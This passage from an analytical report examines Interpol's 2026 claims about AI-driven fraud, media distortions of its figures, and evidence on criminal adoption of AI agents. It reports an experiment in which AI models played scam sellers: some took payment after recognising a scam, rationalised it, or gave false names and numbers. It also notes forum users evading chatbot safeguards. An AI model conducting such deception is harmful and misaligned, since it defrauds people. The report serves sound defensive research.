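| Interpol, assessment | "estimated to be 4.5 times more profitable" | Revenue became profit |
| Interpol, press release | "is 4.5 times more profitable" | The estimate became a fact |
| PTI | More profitable "as" agents can run campaigns | Agents became the cause |
| Help Net Security | "Investigators believe" it is about 4.5 times | A company's figure became a police finding |
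| Particle News | "up to 4.5 times" | A ratio of averages became a maximum |
| BioCatch | Not "a ceiling" but "a baseline" | A ratio of averages became a minimum |
| ThreatCluster | "4.5 times more revenue" | Profit became revenue again |

BioCatch at least supported its reading by arguing that the tools would improve and criminals would share them. That could raise the ratio. But if most gangs adopt AI and compete for the same victims, their advantage over the remaining gangs may shrink. And if the ratio mostly reflects the size of the gangs that buy AI tools, better tools would not change it much.

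The Irish Examiner made a more serious mistake with another number. Its article, headlined *Interpol: Fraud up by 70% and will escalate further due to AI*, opened by saying that reported fraud in Europe had surged by almost 70 per cent in 2025. That figure is the 69 per cent rise in fraud-related Notices and Diffusions from European countries, which does not measure reports from victims. The headline also leaves out Europe, so the figure appears to be global, but the global rise was 54 per cent.

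The mistake was easy to make. According to the same article, provisional Irish police statistics had shown a 73 per cent increase in fraud offences in 2025, so a European figure of 70 per cent would have looked plausible to an Irish reporter. Help Net Security had correctly described the global figure as a rise in Notices and Diffusions, but later wrote that Europe "recorded a 69% increase" without repeating what had increased. A reader who started at that paragraph would naturally assume it was fraud.

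Reports of the USD 442 billion loss estimate varied even more. Bottomline, a payments software company, quoted Urquiza as saying "close to half a trillion US dollars" in Vienna, which rounds the estimate up by USD 58 billion, or 13 per cent. Bottomline then wrote that fraud was "nearing" USD 500 billion a year, which made the rounding look like growth. *Global Fraud Summit 2026* (Murat, 2026), an account by a Global Ledger executive who attended the same summit, put annual losses at only "tens of billions". The two accounts of the summit therefore differ by a factor of at least five.

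This Week in Fraud called the USD 442 billion a "realized loss figure", but GASA had extrapolated it from a survey, not added up actual losses. The newsletter also said that the USD 439 million police had recovered was "well under" a tenth of one per cent of that figure, when it is almost exactly a tenth of one per cent. More importantly, the comparison makes the response to fraud look weaker than it was, because the USD 439 million came from a single operation, Haechi VI, which ran in 40 countries from April to August 2025. Other police operations and banks also recovered money.

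The Irish Examiner said Interpol had described the loss estimate as a minimum because many victims never report fraud. Interpol wrote that under-reporting makes losses hard to estimate, but it did not call the figure a minimum. Under-reporting to the police is also a poor reason to treat the figure as one, because GASA's survey asked people directly and would have counted many frauds they had never reported.

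Some headlines attributed the whole $442 billion to AI, including MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Global Financial Fraud Reaches $442B, Driven by Autonomous AI Scams*. ThreatCluster's title made nearly the same claim. This is the most misleading of the changes, because it presents an estimate of losses from every kind of scam as a measurement of the damage done by AI.

AI-generated summaries can add to the confusion, as in a 20 April entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The summary lists autonomous agents among the technologies that criminals increasingly use for large-scale fraud. But the entry's explanation of why the case counts as an incident mentions only generative AI, which scammers had used to impersonate tax officials. The entry does not name Interpol, and the OECD notes that it does not represent the organisation's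 official views.

### Does lawful business show what criminals will do?

TechRadar doubted that AI agents would spread among criminals, because they had not yet been fully proven in lawful work. BioCatch, by contrast, argued that agents appeal to criminals for the same reasons they appeal to companies, and that criminals will adopt them sooner than companies because they have no procurement department or risk committee to slow them down.

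*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) provides the best evidence on this comparison. The researchers, from Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, treat groups of cybercriminals as small technology start-ups and ask how such firms adopt new tools. They searched a database of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels for discussions of AI from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, onwards. They used machine learning and also read samples themselves.

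One paper considered two ways AI might change cybercrime. In the more dramatic one, someone packages the work of a whole gang into software that a single person can run for passive income. This is close to Interpol's description of an agent that carries out an entire scheme. In the more modest one, coding assistants let beginners do work that used to require skill, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same.

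The researchers found little sign of either. Skilled criminals used AI to check code and look things up, much as other programmers do. Beginners gained little from coding assistants because they could already obtain ready-made scripts. The safeguards on mainstream chatbots also seemed to work, although some forum users were having early success getting around them. Ben Collier, one of the researchers, summed up the message to industry as "don't panic yet" when the University of Edinburgh publicised the study on 4 May.

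Hughes and colleagues' results suggest that BioCatch overestimated how quickly criminals innovate. Criminal start-ups don't have compliance departments, but they also lack outside investors, reliable information about what works and protection from competitors who might rob them. The researchers argue that underground groups rarely invent new technology and are much better at adapting mature products made by others. Most of the AI they found in use was mainstream software rather than tools made for criminals.

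If criminals mostly borrow mature products, slow progress in lawful business is a reason to expect slow progress in crime, as TechRadar assumed. But criminal use would then grow once the lawful products improved. The comparison between business and crime is therefore better evidence about timing than about whether criminals will ever use agents widely.

TechRadar's premise was also less true in some fields than in others. Hughes and colleagues describe software development as a notable early use of AI, with agents that read and change a program's files in a loop. They report more mixed results elsewhere, including a well-known finding that 95 per cent of business projects with generative AI had failed, though other researchers have criticised its methods. The one detailed criminal case that Interpol cited involved a coding agent, as one would expect if criminals follow lawful users in adopting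 AI.

The comparison is weakest on mistakes. An agent may be good enough for fraud well before it is good enough for customer service, because a bank cannot use an agent that gives many of its customers false information, while a scammer can accept a very high failure rate. The agent in the earlier example broke even with one success in a thousand.

This may help explain the exceptions the researchers found. AI was making a difference in manipulating search results, running networks of fake social media accounts, writing first messages to victims and carrying out some forms of romance scam. Criminals had already automated much of this work, and they lose little when a single attempt fails. The exceptions include some of the frauds that most worried Interpol, so the study is less reassuring about fraud than about hacking.

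Hughes and colleagues studied the cybercrime underground and deliberately left out serious organised crime and states, so their work also does not cover the groups that run scam centres. A syndicate with hundreds of workers could pay for its own AI system and would have no reason to discuss it on a public forum. Forum posts are good evidence of what ordinary cybercriminals try and what they complain about, but a study based on them could easily miss a few large, secretive users.

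The researchers were not replying to Interpol. Independent comment on the assessment was scarce in April, and little of it addressed the claim about agents. Most public reactions came from journalists and companies that sell services to fight financial crime, though banks, police forces and academics may have discussed the assessment privately.

Some commentators in the security industry were sceptical too. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that criminals mainly used AI to speed up routine tasks such as translating messages and sorting stolen data, and were not embracing fully autonomous hacking systems "as expected". Rapid7 would probably sell more if its customers feared autonomous attackers, which makes its doubts somewhat more credible. An opinion piece in Cyber Daily similarly argued that defenders should worry about AI making ordinary criminals more productive, though it accepted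 that autonomy could matter someday.

### BioCatch's remedy

BioCatch recommended behavioural monitoring, which it sells. Its software checks whether a person's behaviour during a banking session differs from the real customer's habits. The company argues that an agent can invent an identity or answer security questions but would find it much harder to imitate a customer's behaviour across many sessions. This argument is reasonable for criminals who log in to someone else's account, but BioCatch's post included no test results to support it.

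The defence is harder to apply when the real customer makes the payment, as in romance baiting. At a security conference that spring, Rick Swenson, who leads fraud management at the American financial company TIAA, described an 87-year-old widow who had tried to send USD 250,000 to a scammer. TIAA blocked the transfer, but its staff spent three and a half weeks working with police, social services and the FBI to persuade her to cancel it. By then she trusted the scammer more than her bank, according to This Week in Fraud.

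Customers' behaviour can still offer clues in such cases. TIAA uses software to search customers' call transcripts for answers that sound scripted, which may mean a scammer is coaching them. This would work whether the coach was a person or an agent. Swenson mainly argued that banks usually see only the last step of a fraud, after weeks of manipulation, and need help from telephone companies and public agencies to act earlier.

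### Are regulators looking at the wrong AI?

On 1 April 2026, Vixio, which provides regulatory analysis to financial firms, published *Interpol Highlights AI Fraud Threat as Regulators Focus on Legitimate Use*. The firm argued that the gap between Interpol's warning and the rules governments were writing was growing. Interpol wanted action against criminals who use AI, while regulators were mostly concerned with how banks use it.

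One of Vixio's three examples was the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which the White House had published in March. It came closest to what Interpol wanted, because it called for laws against copying people's faces and voices without permission. But it was not binding, and it also emphasised innovation and proposed overriding state AI laws.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore had worked with 24 industry partners on a toolkit that helps financial firms manage the risks of their own AI systems, including agents. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had called agentic AI a live policy issue and was concerned with who is accountable and liable when a system acts without direct human oversight.

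The examples support Vixio's description of AI rules, but they are weak evidence that governments were neglecting AI fraud. Financial regulators supervise licensed firms, not scam centres, and acting against criminals is mostly the job of police, prosecutors and legislators. By March, the British government had published a fraud strategy and was paying for Interpol's new task force, although Britain looks inactive if one considers only the Financial Conduct Authority.

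Interpol asked regulators for measures such as stricter oversight of cryptocurrency companies, better identity checks and real-time monitoring of transactions. Rules requiring these measures can stop fraud without mentioning AI, so a survey of AI policies would miss them. To show a gap, Vixio would have had to compare countries' rules on payments and cryptocurrency with Interpol's recommendations.

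The gap was clearer in criminal law. Interpol wanted a new offence for malicious impersonation with generative AI, and only the American framework among Vixio's three examples pointed towards one. Neither the three examples nor Interpol's recommendations dealt with criminals who use agents.

Vixio also described the threat as more complete than Interpol had. It wrote that generative AI and agents let criminals automate the whole life cycle of a fraud, including "laundering proceeds". Interpol's list of what agents can do ends with the ransom note and doesn't include laundering. The addition matters to banks because they have the best chance of stopping a criminal at the cash-out.

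Vixio concluded that financial firms would remain responsible for defence for now, and it recommended Singapore's toolkit as a model. It suggested that a bank with better control of its own AI might notice unusual behaviour earlier. This benefit seems modest, since even a bank with perfectly documented AI systems can let a customer send her savings to a fake trading platform.

Collier's argument is a better reason to regulate lawful AI. He told the University of Edinburgh that the immediate danger came from companies and members of the public adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little effort or skill. For example, a customer might let an agent pay bills, and a criminal might trick it into paying a false one. The criminal would not need an agent, and the answers to the British regulator's questions about accountability would determine who bears the loss.

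## May to December 2026: what later cases and figures show

Much of what Interpol published after May 2026 concerns crimes from before its March warning. Its June report on cybercrime in Asia and the South Pacific covers the period up to March 2025, and its August report on Africa covers 2025. Operation First Light began in January 2026. These sources can show whether police had come across AI agents in fraud cases by March, but not how fraud changed afterwards. The newer evidence comes from an experiment published in November and a wave of break-ins that autumn.

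### Jetton's remarks in May and June

Neal Jetton, Interpol's cybercrime director, was speaking about AI in general when he discussed chatbots and automated phishing services in May. According to Digital Watch, law enforcement officials said that AI "may increase" the scale and profitability of some cybercrime. This is more cautious than Interpol's March press release, which gave the 4.5 ratio as a fact. Digital Watch itself concluded that AI was "effectively industrialising cybercrime" because fraudsters now needed less skill.

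In June, Jetton told the broadcaster CNA that AI was "not necessarily creating brand new crime types" but was increasing the scale, scope and efficiency of existing ones (CNA's *AI supercharging online scams across Asia, warns Interpol's cybercrime chief* (2026)). The article's examples are phishing emails, deepfakes and cloned voices, all products of generative AI.

Two days earlier, Interpol (2026) had published its assessment for Asia and the South Pacific. It covers 18 member countries, according to Digital Watch's *INTERPOL report warns of rising cybercrime across Asia-Pacific*, and more than half of those surveyed said cybercrime made up at least 30 per cent of their recorded crime. Singapore Law Watch quoted a comment on the findings that criminals were using AI, rented ransomware and social engineering "on an industrial scale". Journalists had used the same phrase about the March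 warning, and in both cases it referred to several methods together, with no mention of agents.

The loss figures from that survey are hard to use. A third of the countries reported more than 10,000 online scams each, and several of these reported losses of over USD 100,000. A country with 10,000 cases and USD 100,000 in losses would have lost only USD 10 per case, so the threshold is too low to show much about the real amounts. Singapore publishes much better data. It recorded 37,308 scams in 2025 with losses of SGD 913.1 million, an average of about SGD 24,500. These figures cover all scams, with or without AI.

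### Operation First Light 2026

Police in 97 countries and territories took part in Operation First Light, which ran from 15 January to 30 April 2026. They arrested 5,811 people and intercepted USD 293 million in illicit assets. They also identified more than 142,000 victims and solved 23,715 of the 152,808 cases they analysed. China's Ministry of Public Security funded the operation.

Interpol did not mention AI when it announced these results on 9 July, so the operation is evidence about fraud only. In Eswatini, police arrested 82 people and found a realistic replica of a Brazilian police station with uniforms, signs and equipment. The gang had used it for video calls, posing as Brazil's Federal Police and telling people that they were victims of a crime and should transfer their money for "safekeeping".

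A generative tool could have produced the background for such a call, and perhaps the officer's face. This gang instead paid for a physical set and people to perform in it. It may not have trusted the software in a long live conversation, or the set may have been cheap enough. The fraud was well organised and international without any obvious need for AI.

The operation's other cases also depended on workers and physical sites. Palau deported 22 people who had worked in two connected scam centres run from hotels, and Sri Lankan police arrested hundreds of suspects over scam centres. These cases fit Interpol's view in March that fraud had industrialized through human labour.

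The criminals may still have used AI. A scam-centre worker who translates messages with a chatbot leaves little sign of it in the victim's complaint, and an investigator who can prove the fraud from bank records doesn't need to look for further evidence. According to Lucente, one reason nobody knows how widely criminals use AI is that police and victim data are not structured to record it.

Several of the operation's successes came from stopping payments. Police blocked 31,014 bank accounts. Singapore and Oman used I-GRIP to stop a transfer of USD 6.6 million from a commodity trading firm to criminals posing as its supplier, much like the 2024 case in Timor Leste. In Macao, police giving a public talk about fraud discovered that one of the participants was being deceived. They intervened before the victim could send nearly USD 372,000 to people impersonating officials.

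Countries issued only 99 Notices and Diffusions during the operation, about one for every 59 arrests. This is another reason not to treat the 54 per cent rise that Interpol reported in March as a measure of fraud.

### Where the 55 per cent came from

On 3 August, Interpol (2026) announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa", although the headline used the weaker word "linked". Both refer to Interpol's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), which is based mainly on a survey of police forces and other authorities, with additional data from five companies and organisations.

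Interpol sent the survey to 49 African member countries, and 36 of them answered. The response rate ranged from 56 per cent in East Africa to 94 per cent in West Africa. Interpol asked how often countries had observed AI in cybercrime cases. The possible answers were "frequently", "occasionally", "rarely", "never" and "not sure". Interpol added the 8 per cent that answered "frequently" to the 47 per cent that answered "occasionally" to get 55 per cent.

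The result is almost certainly a share of countries, although Interpol's report describes it as a share of cases. A country can see cases involving AI "occasionally", but a single case either involves AI or does not. The percentages also match whole numbers of countries, since 17 of 36 is 47 per cent and 3 of 36 is 8 per cent.

The share of countries that see AI used in crime can be much larger than the share of cases that involve it. Suppose each of the 36 countries had 1,000 cases, and AI was involved in 60 per cent of them in three countries, 10 per cent in 17 countries and none in the other 16. More than half of the countries would then have seen AI at least occasionally, but only 3,500 of the 36,000 cases, or about 10 per cent, would have involved it. These figures are invented, and the survey gives no way to calculate the true share in Africa.

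"Linked" therefore means that police in about 20 countries said they had seen AI used in some of their cases. Its use may have ranged from correcting the grammar of an email to producing a fake video of a politician. Interpol calls the result a "dramatic increase from previous years", but gives no figure from earlier years for the same question.

Many of the police who answered were poorly equipped to judge whether AI had been used. According to the same survey, only 22 per cent of digital forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and Interpol writes that most frontline officers have no training in recognising AI-generated content. Untrained officers will miss some uses of AI, but they may also suspect it behind any well-written message, so it is unclear whether the answers overstate or understate its use.

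News reports stated the claim more strongly. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol*, wrote that "AI-driven" crime made up 55 per cent of the total, which suggests that AI was the main force behind each case. *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* (2026), from the investigative journalism network OCCRP, describes AI as "powering" more than half of reported cybercrimes.

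The two articles also disagree about the number of countries. Muncaster refers to Interpol's "36 member countries on the continent", as if the 36 that answered were all of Interpol's African members. OCCRP gives the number as 26, although Interpol consistently writes 36. This may be a typing error, or OCCRP may have confused the number with the finding on scam centres. In that finding, 72 per cent of the 36 countries, or 26, reported scam centres, including countries where police considered them only "slightly present".

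### What the African report contains about agents

AI agents appear in the African report only in a diagram by the security company TrendAI. It shows a possible design for a criminal system, with separate agents for studying targets, phishing and fraud, and a planning component above them. Interpol does not discuss the diagram in the text or connect it to any case.

In the text, Interpol does write that criminals use AI "to automate every stage of the attack lifecycle", and Jetton repeated this in the press release. This differs from the similar March claim that agents can run entire schemes, because a gang can use AI at every stage while people decide what happens between the stages, as in the fraud cases that Anthropic described in 2025.

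The report's clearest example of AI acting alone is a ransomware program that writes and adapts its own code. Interpol calls it an "emerging strain" in one chapter, but three pages later says it "remains a concept created in academia". No criminal had used it. It also concerns extortion, as does the Anthropic case behind the March claim.

Other evidence concerns generative AI. Fraudsters used deepfake videos of national leaders and influencers to advertise fake trading platforms that they claimed ran on AI. In Senegal, criminals tried to divert USD 7.9 million from a petroleum company through a business email compromise, but the authorities froze the destination account. Interpol writes that criminals now use AI to imitate executives' emails, but does not say whether they did so in this case.

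Some figures cited alongside claims about AI have little to do with AI. The press release mentions 600,000 detections of sextortion in the same sentence as deepfakes, and Muncaster listed the two together. According to the full report, most of these detections were bulk emails, sent by a network of infected computers, that demanded cryptocurrency and threatened to release intimate images. Sending such emails can be automated without generative AI or an agent.

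In the survey, 97 per cent of countries reported mobile money fraud, more than any other type. In Kenya, criminals obtained about 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards in 2025, often by deceiving phone company staff, and used them to take an estimated USD 3.8 million from mobile wallets. That is roughly USD 31 per card, so the fraud depends on volume. Tanzania reported 19 per cent fewer mobile fraud attempts after it enforced SIM registration more strictly.

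The report's evidence on false identities may be the most relevant to AI agents. Interpol writes that criminals used AI to help combine real and invented personal data into identities, which they then used to open bank accounts, take out loans and register SIM cards. If they can do this reliably, they will need fewer money mules, and cashing out will limit them less. Interpol doesn't say how many accounts were opened this way, and its main source is a company that sells identity checks. It also reports that gangs kept recruiting mules through fake job advertisements, which suggests that they still needed real people's accounts.

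### Did African losses double?

Interpol also said in its August press release that losses from cybercrime in Africa had risen from USD 192 million to USD 484 million since 2024, mainly because of AI-assisted scams, stolen credentials and automated social engineering. According to the report, the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000, and the loss figures come from Microsoft.

Almost the same numbers appear in the results of two police operations. Interpol's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) reports that Operation Serengeti identified more than 35,000 victims and nearly USD 193 million in losses in September and October 2024. Its successor, Serengeti 2.0, ran from June to August 2025 and found nearly 88,000 victims, according to Interpol's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025). New Lines Magazine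 puts those victims' losses at nearly USD 485 million.

The "doubling" thus appears to compare what police uncovered in two operations of a few months each. A single case explains the whole increase.

| | Victims | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Serengeti, 2024 | 35,000 | USD 193 million |
| Serengeti 2.0, 2025 | 88,000 | USD 485 million |
| Of which the Zambian investment scheme | 65,000 | USD 300 million |
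| Serengeti 2.0 without that scheme | 23,000 | USD 185 million |

Without the Zambian scheme, both the number of victims and the losses would have fallen. The total also depended on when police raided that gang. The comparison is therefore not evidence that AI doubled losses, and it is weak evidence of whether cybercrime in Africa grew at all.

The same Interpol report puts the direct economic damage from cybercrime in Africa at no less than USD 5 billion in 2025, about ten times the figure in Interpol's press release. The damage may well have grown since 2024, but the report gives no comparable estimate for that year.

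In a review also published in August, Lucente repeats the March claim about agents, citing Interpol for a "step-change in capability" and for agents that are "increasingly able" to automate entire campaigns. "Increasingly" implies a trend, but Interpol had given no evidence of one.

Police pressure on scam centres increased in the first half of 2026, which could have given gangs a reason to replace captive workers with software. But the main response Lucente reports is that gangs moved to countries with weaker governments. Gangs that take their workers with them presumably still need them, although they could also automate part of the work.

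### What Watne told CNBC

On 1 October, Interpol's chief information security officer, Bjørn Watne, told the American broadcaster CNBC at a technology conference in Singapore that AI was mainly adding speed and scale to techniques criminals already used, rather than revolutionising them. He said fraudsters could approach many victims at once, and that better translation and digital identities made false contacts harder to recognise. The Thai news site RYT9's *อินเตอร์โพลเตือน AI ทำให้ภัยคุกคามไซเบอร์รุนแรงขึ้น* and the Ukrainian site Finance.ua's *Інтерпол попередив про прискорення кібершахрайства через ШІ* give matching accounts of the interview.

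This agrees with what Jetton had said in June and with most of the March assessment, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that agents can carry out entire schemes. Watne was concerned about agents because an AI system acting for its user can make mistakes that cause physical harm, for example in a driverless car. He also worried that people are careful with a bank PIN but readily give apps and devices access to their data. He does not mention criminals using agents to commit fraud in either summary.

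Watne had not necessarily rejected the March claim. A romance-baiting scheme run entirely by an agent would still be a familiar crime, and "speed and scale" could describe it quite well. His job is also to protect information systems, which may explain why he advised companies to work out which of their assets criminals would most want, and then to learn how those criminals operate. Still, an Interpol official had an opportunity to repeat the warning about criminal agents six months later and apparently talked about other risks.

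Interpol set similar priorities that autumn. On 18 October, Interpol (2026) launched a public campaign with three AI-generated videos that show how scammers imitate relatives and colleagues. It warned that deepfakes, once a problem mainly for public figures, increasingly threatened private citizens. Its General Assembly also passed several resolutions, and Interpol (2026) listed the fight against "AI-enabled cybercrime", which covers both generative AI and agents, among their most important subjects.

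### An AI seller and 1,200 simulated conversations

In an experiment published in November, Squire (2026), who works for the security company F-Secure, tested whether commercial AI models would conduct a scam conversation if asked. *I Do Intend to Deliver* uses a simple fraud from online marketplaces, in which the seller offers free furniture, asks the buyer to pay for delivery in advance, and never delivers it.

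Ten models each played the seller in 120 conversations, asking for a delivery fee of USD 70 or half of it up front. The same model also played the buyer, who had one of four characters. In 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61 per cent), the buyer paid something in advance, typically by the third exchange. Two human coders checked samples of the results and largely agreed with the automatic labels.

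| Buyer | What the buyer wanted before paying | Conversations in which the seller took part | Buyer paid in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Payment details | 255 | 89% |
| Progressive | Also a delivery date and stable terms | 260 | 87% |
| Cautious | Also some reduction of the risk | 253 | 92% |
| Guarded | Signs of a real person who could be found again | 236 | 21% |

The cautious buyers did no better than the credulous ones, because most sellers offered to take half of the USD 70 fee on delivery, and a buyer who accepted still lost USD 35. The guarded buyers resisted much better, but some sellers gave them an invented name or phone number. The most willing model gave a false number in 16 conversations with guarded buyers and was paid in all 16.

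These percentages cannot predict how real people would behave. The buyers were models instructed to want the furniture, and they had been told they were in a simulation. Because each model played both parts, a high payment rate could mean a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer. The earlier experiments with human volunteers are better evidence on persuasion. Squire's study is more informative about the models' willingness and cost.

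Eight of the ten models took part in nearly every conversation. Their instructions described a sale with a delivery fee and did not state that the furniture was imaginary. A model could reasonably have believed the sale was genuine, which makes the result less damning. In 472 conversations, however, the seller's reasoning or messages showed that it recognised a likely scam, and in 133 of these it took the money anyway. Some models justified this by citing their good intentions. One reasoned that it did "intend to deliver", although it had no furniture or van.

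Other models protected the buyer. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 conversations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 seldom refused, but in 88 of the 113 conversations it joined, it agreed that the buyer would pay nothing until delivery. Squire therefore argues that safety tests should measure what happens to the victim's money, because counting refusals would miss this behaviour. Criminals can choose which model to use, so one careful developer does not prevent the fraud if others are less careful.

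Meta's model often stopped selling and warned the buyer. In some conversations the buyer, played by the same model, treated the warning as an attempt to manipulate it, and one of these buyers paid anyway. Developers train models to distrust instructions hidden in other people's messages, and a genuine warning can look similar. This could become a problem if people let AI agents shop for them.

Generating both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost USD 18.12, or about 1.5 cents per conversation. At that rate, a scammer who collects USD 35 per payment would need one payment in about 2,300 conversations to cover the cost of the AI. Captive workers may still be cheaper than AI for courtships with thousands of messages, but for a scam of three or four messages, cost is no longer an obstacle.

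If a marketplace closed each account after ten conversations, the scammer would have to keep buying new identities. At the prices scam-centre insiders had quoted, these would add USD 7 to USD 10 to each conversation, several hundred times the cost of the AI. The scammer would then need between 10 and 14 per cent of buyers to pay a USD 70 fee to break even. Closing accounts quickly could therefore make this fraud unprofitable.

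Squire tested only the conversation, leaving out creating an account, placing the advertisement and moving the money. The experiment shows that many developers' safeguards would not have stopped their models from doing the seller's part, but it does not show an agent carrying out a fraud from start to finish.

### Agents in the autumn cyberattacks

The strongest sign that criminals were adopting agents came from computer break-ins. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that combined automated tools with cheap, openly available models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. Ordinary good security would have prevented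 nearly all of those it had seen.

Japan also recorded a sudden increase. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches are thought to have involved AI, but the count is not limited to those that did. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

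These reports weaken the argument, common in the spring, that criminals would be slow to adopt agents. They fit better with Hughes and colleagues' view that criminals adopt technology once others have made it reliable and cheap. They also make the 2025 Anthropic case look less like an isolated incident.

These findings are not yet evidence about fraud, because breaking into computers requires different abilities from winning a person's trust. The agencies also counted attacks and breaches, which don't show how many people lost money or whether an agent helped deceive them. Attackers who target infrastructure may want to spy or cause disruption rather than make money.

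Break-ins could still lead to more fraud later. A fraudster can use stolen customer records to learn who banks where, and a stolen mailbox to learn which supplier is about to send an invoice. Criminals who buy this data may commit the fraud by hand. To find out whether criminals were using agents for fraud as well as break-ins, investigators would have to trace stolen records to the victims and establish whether a person or an agent had written to them.
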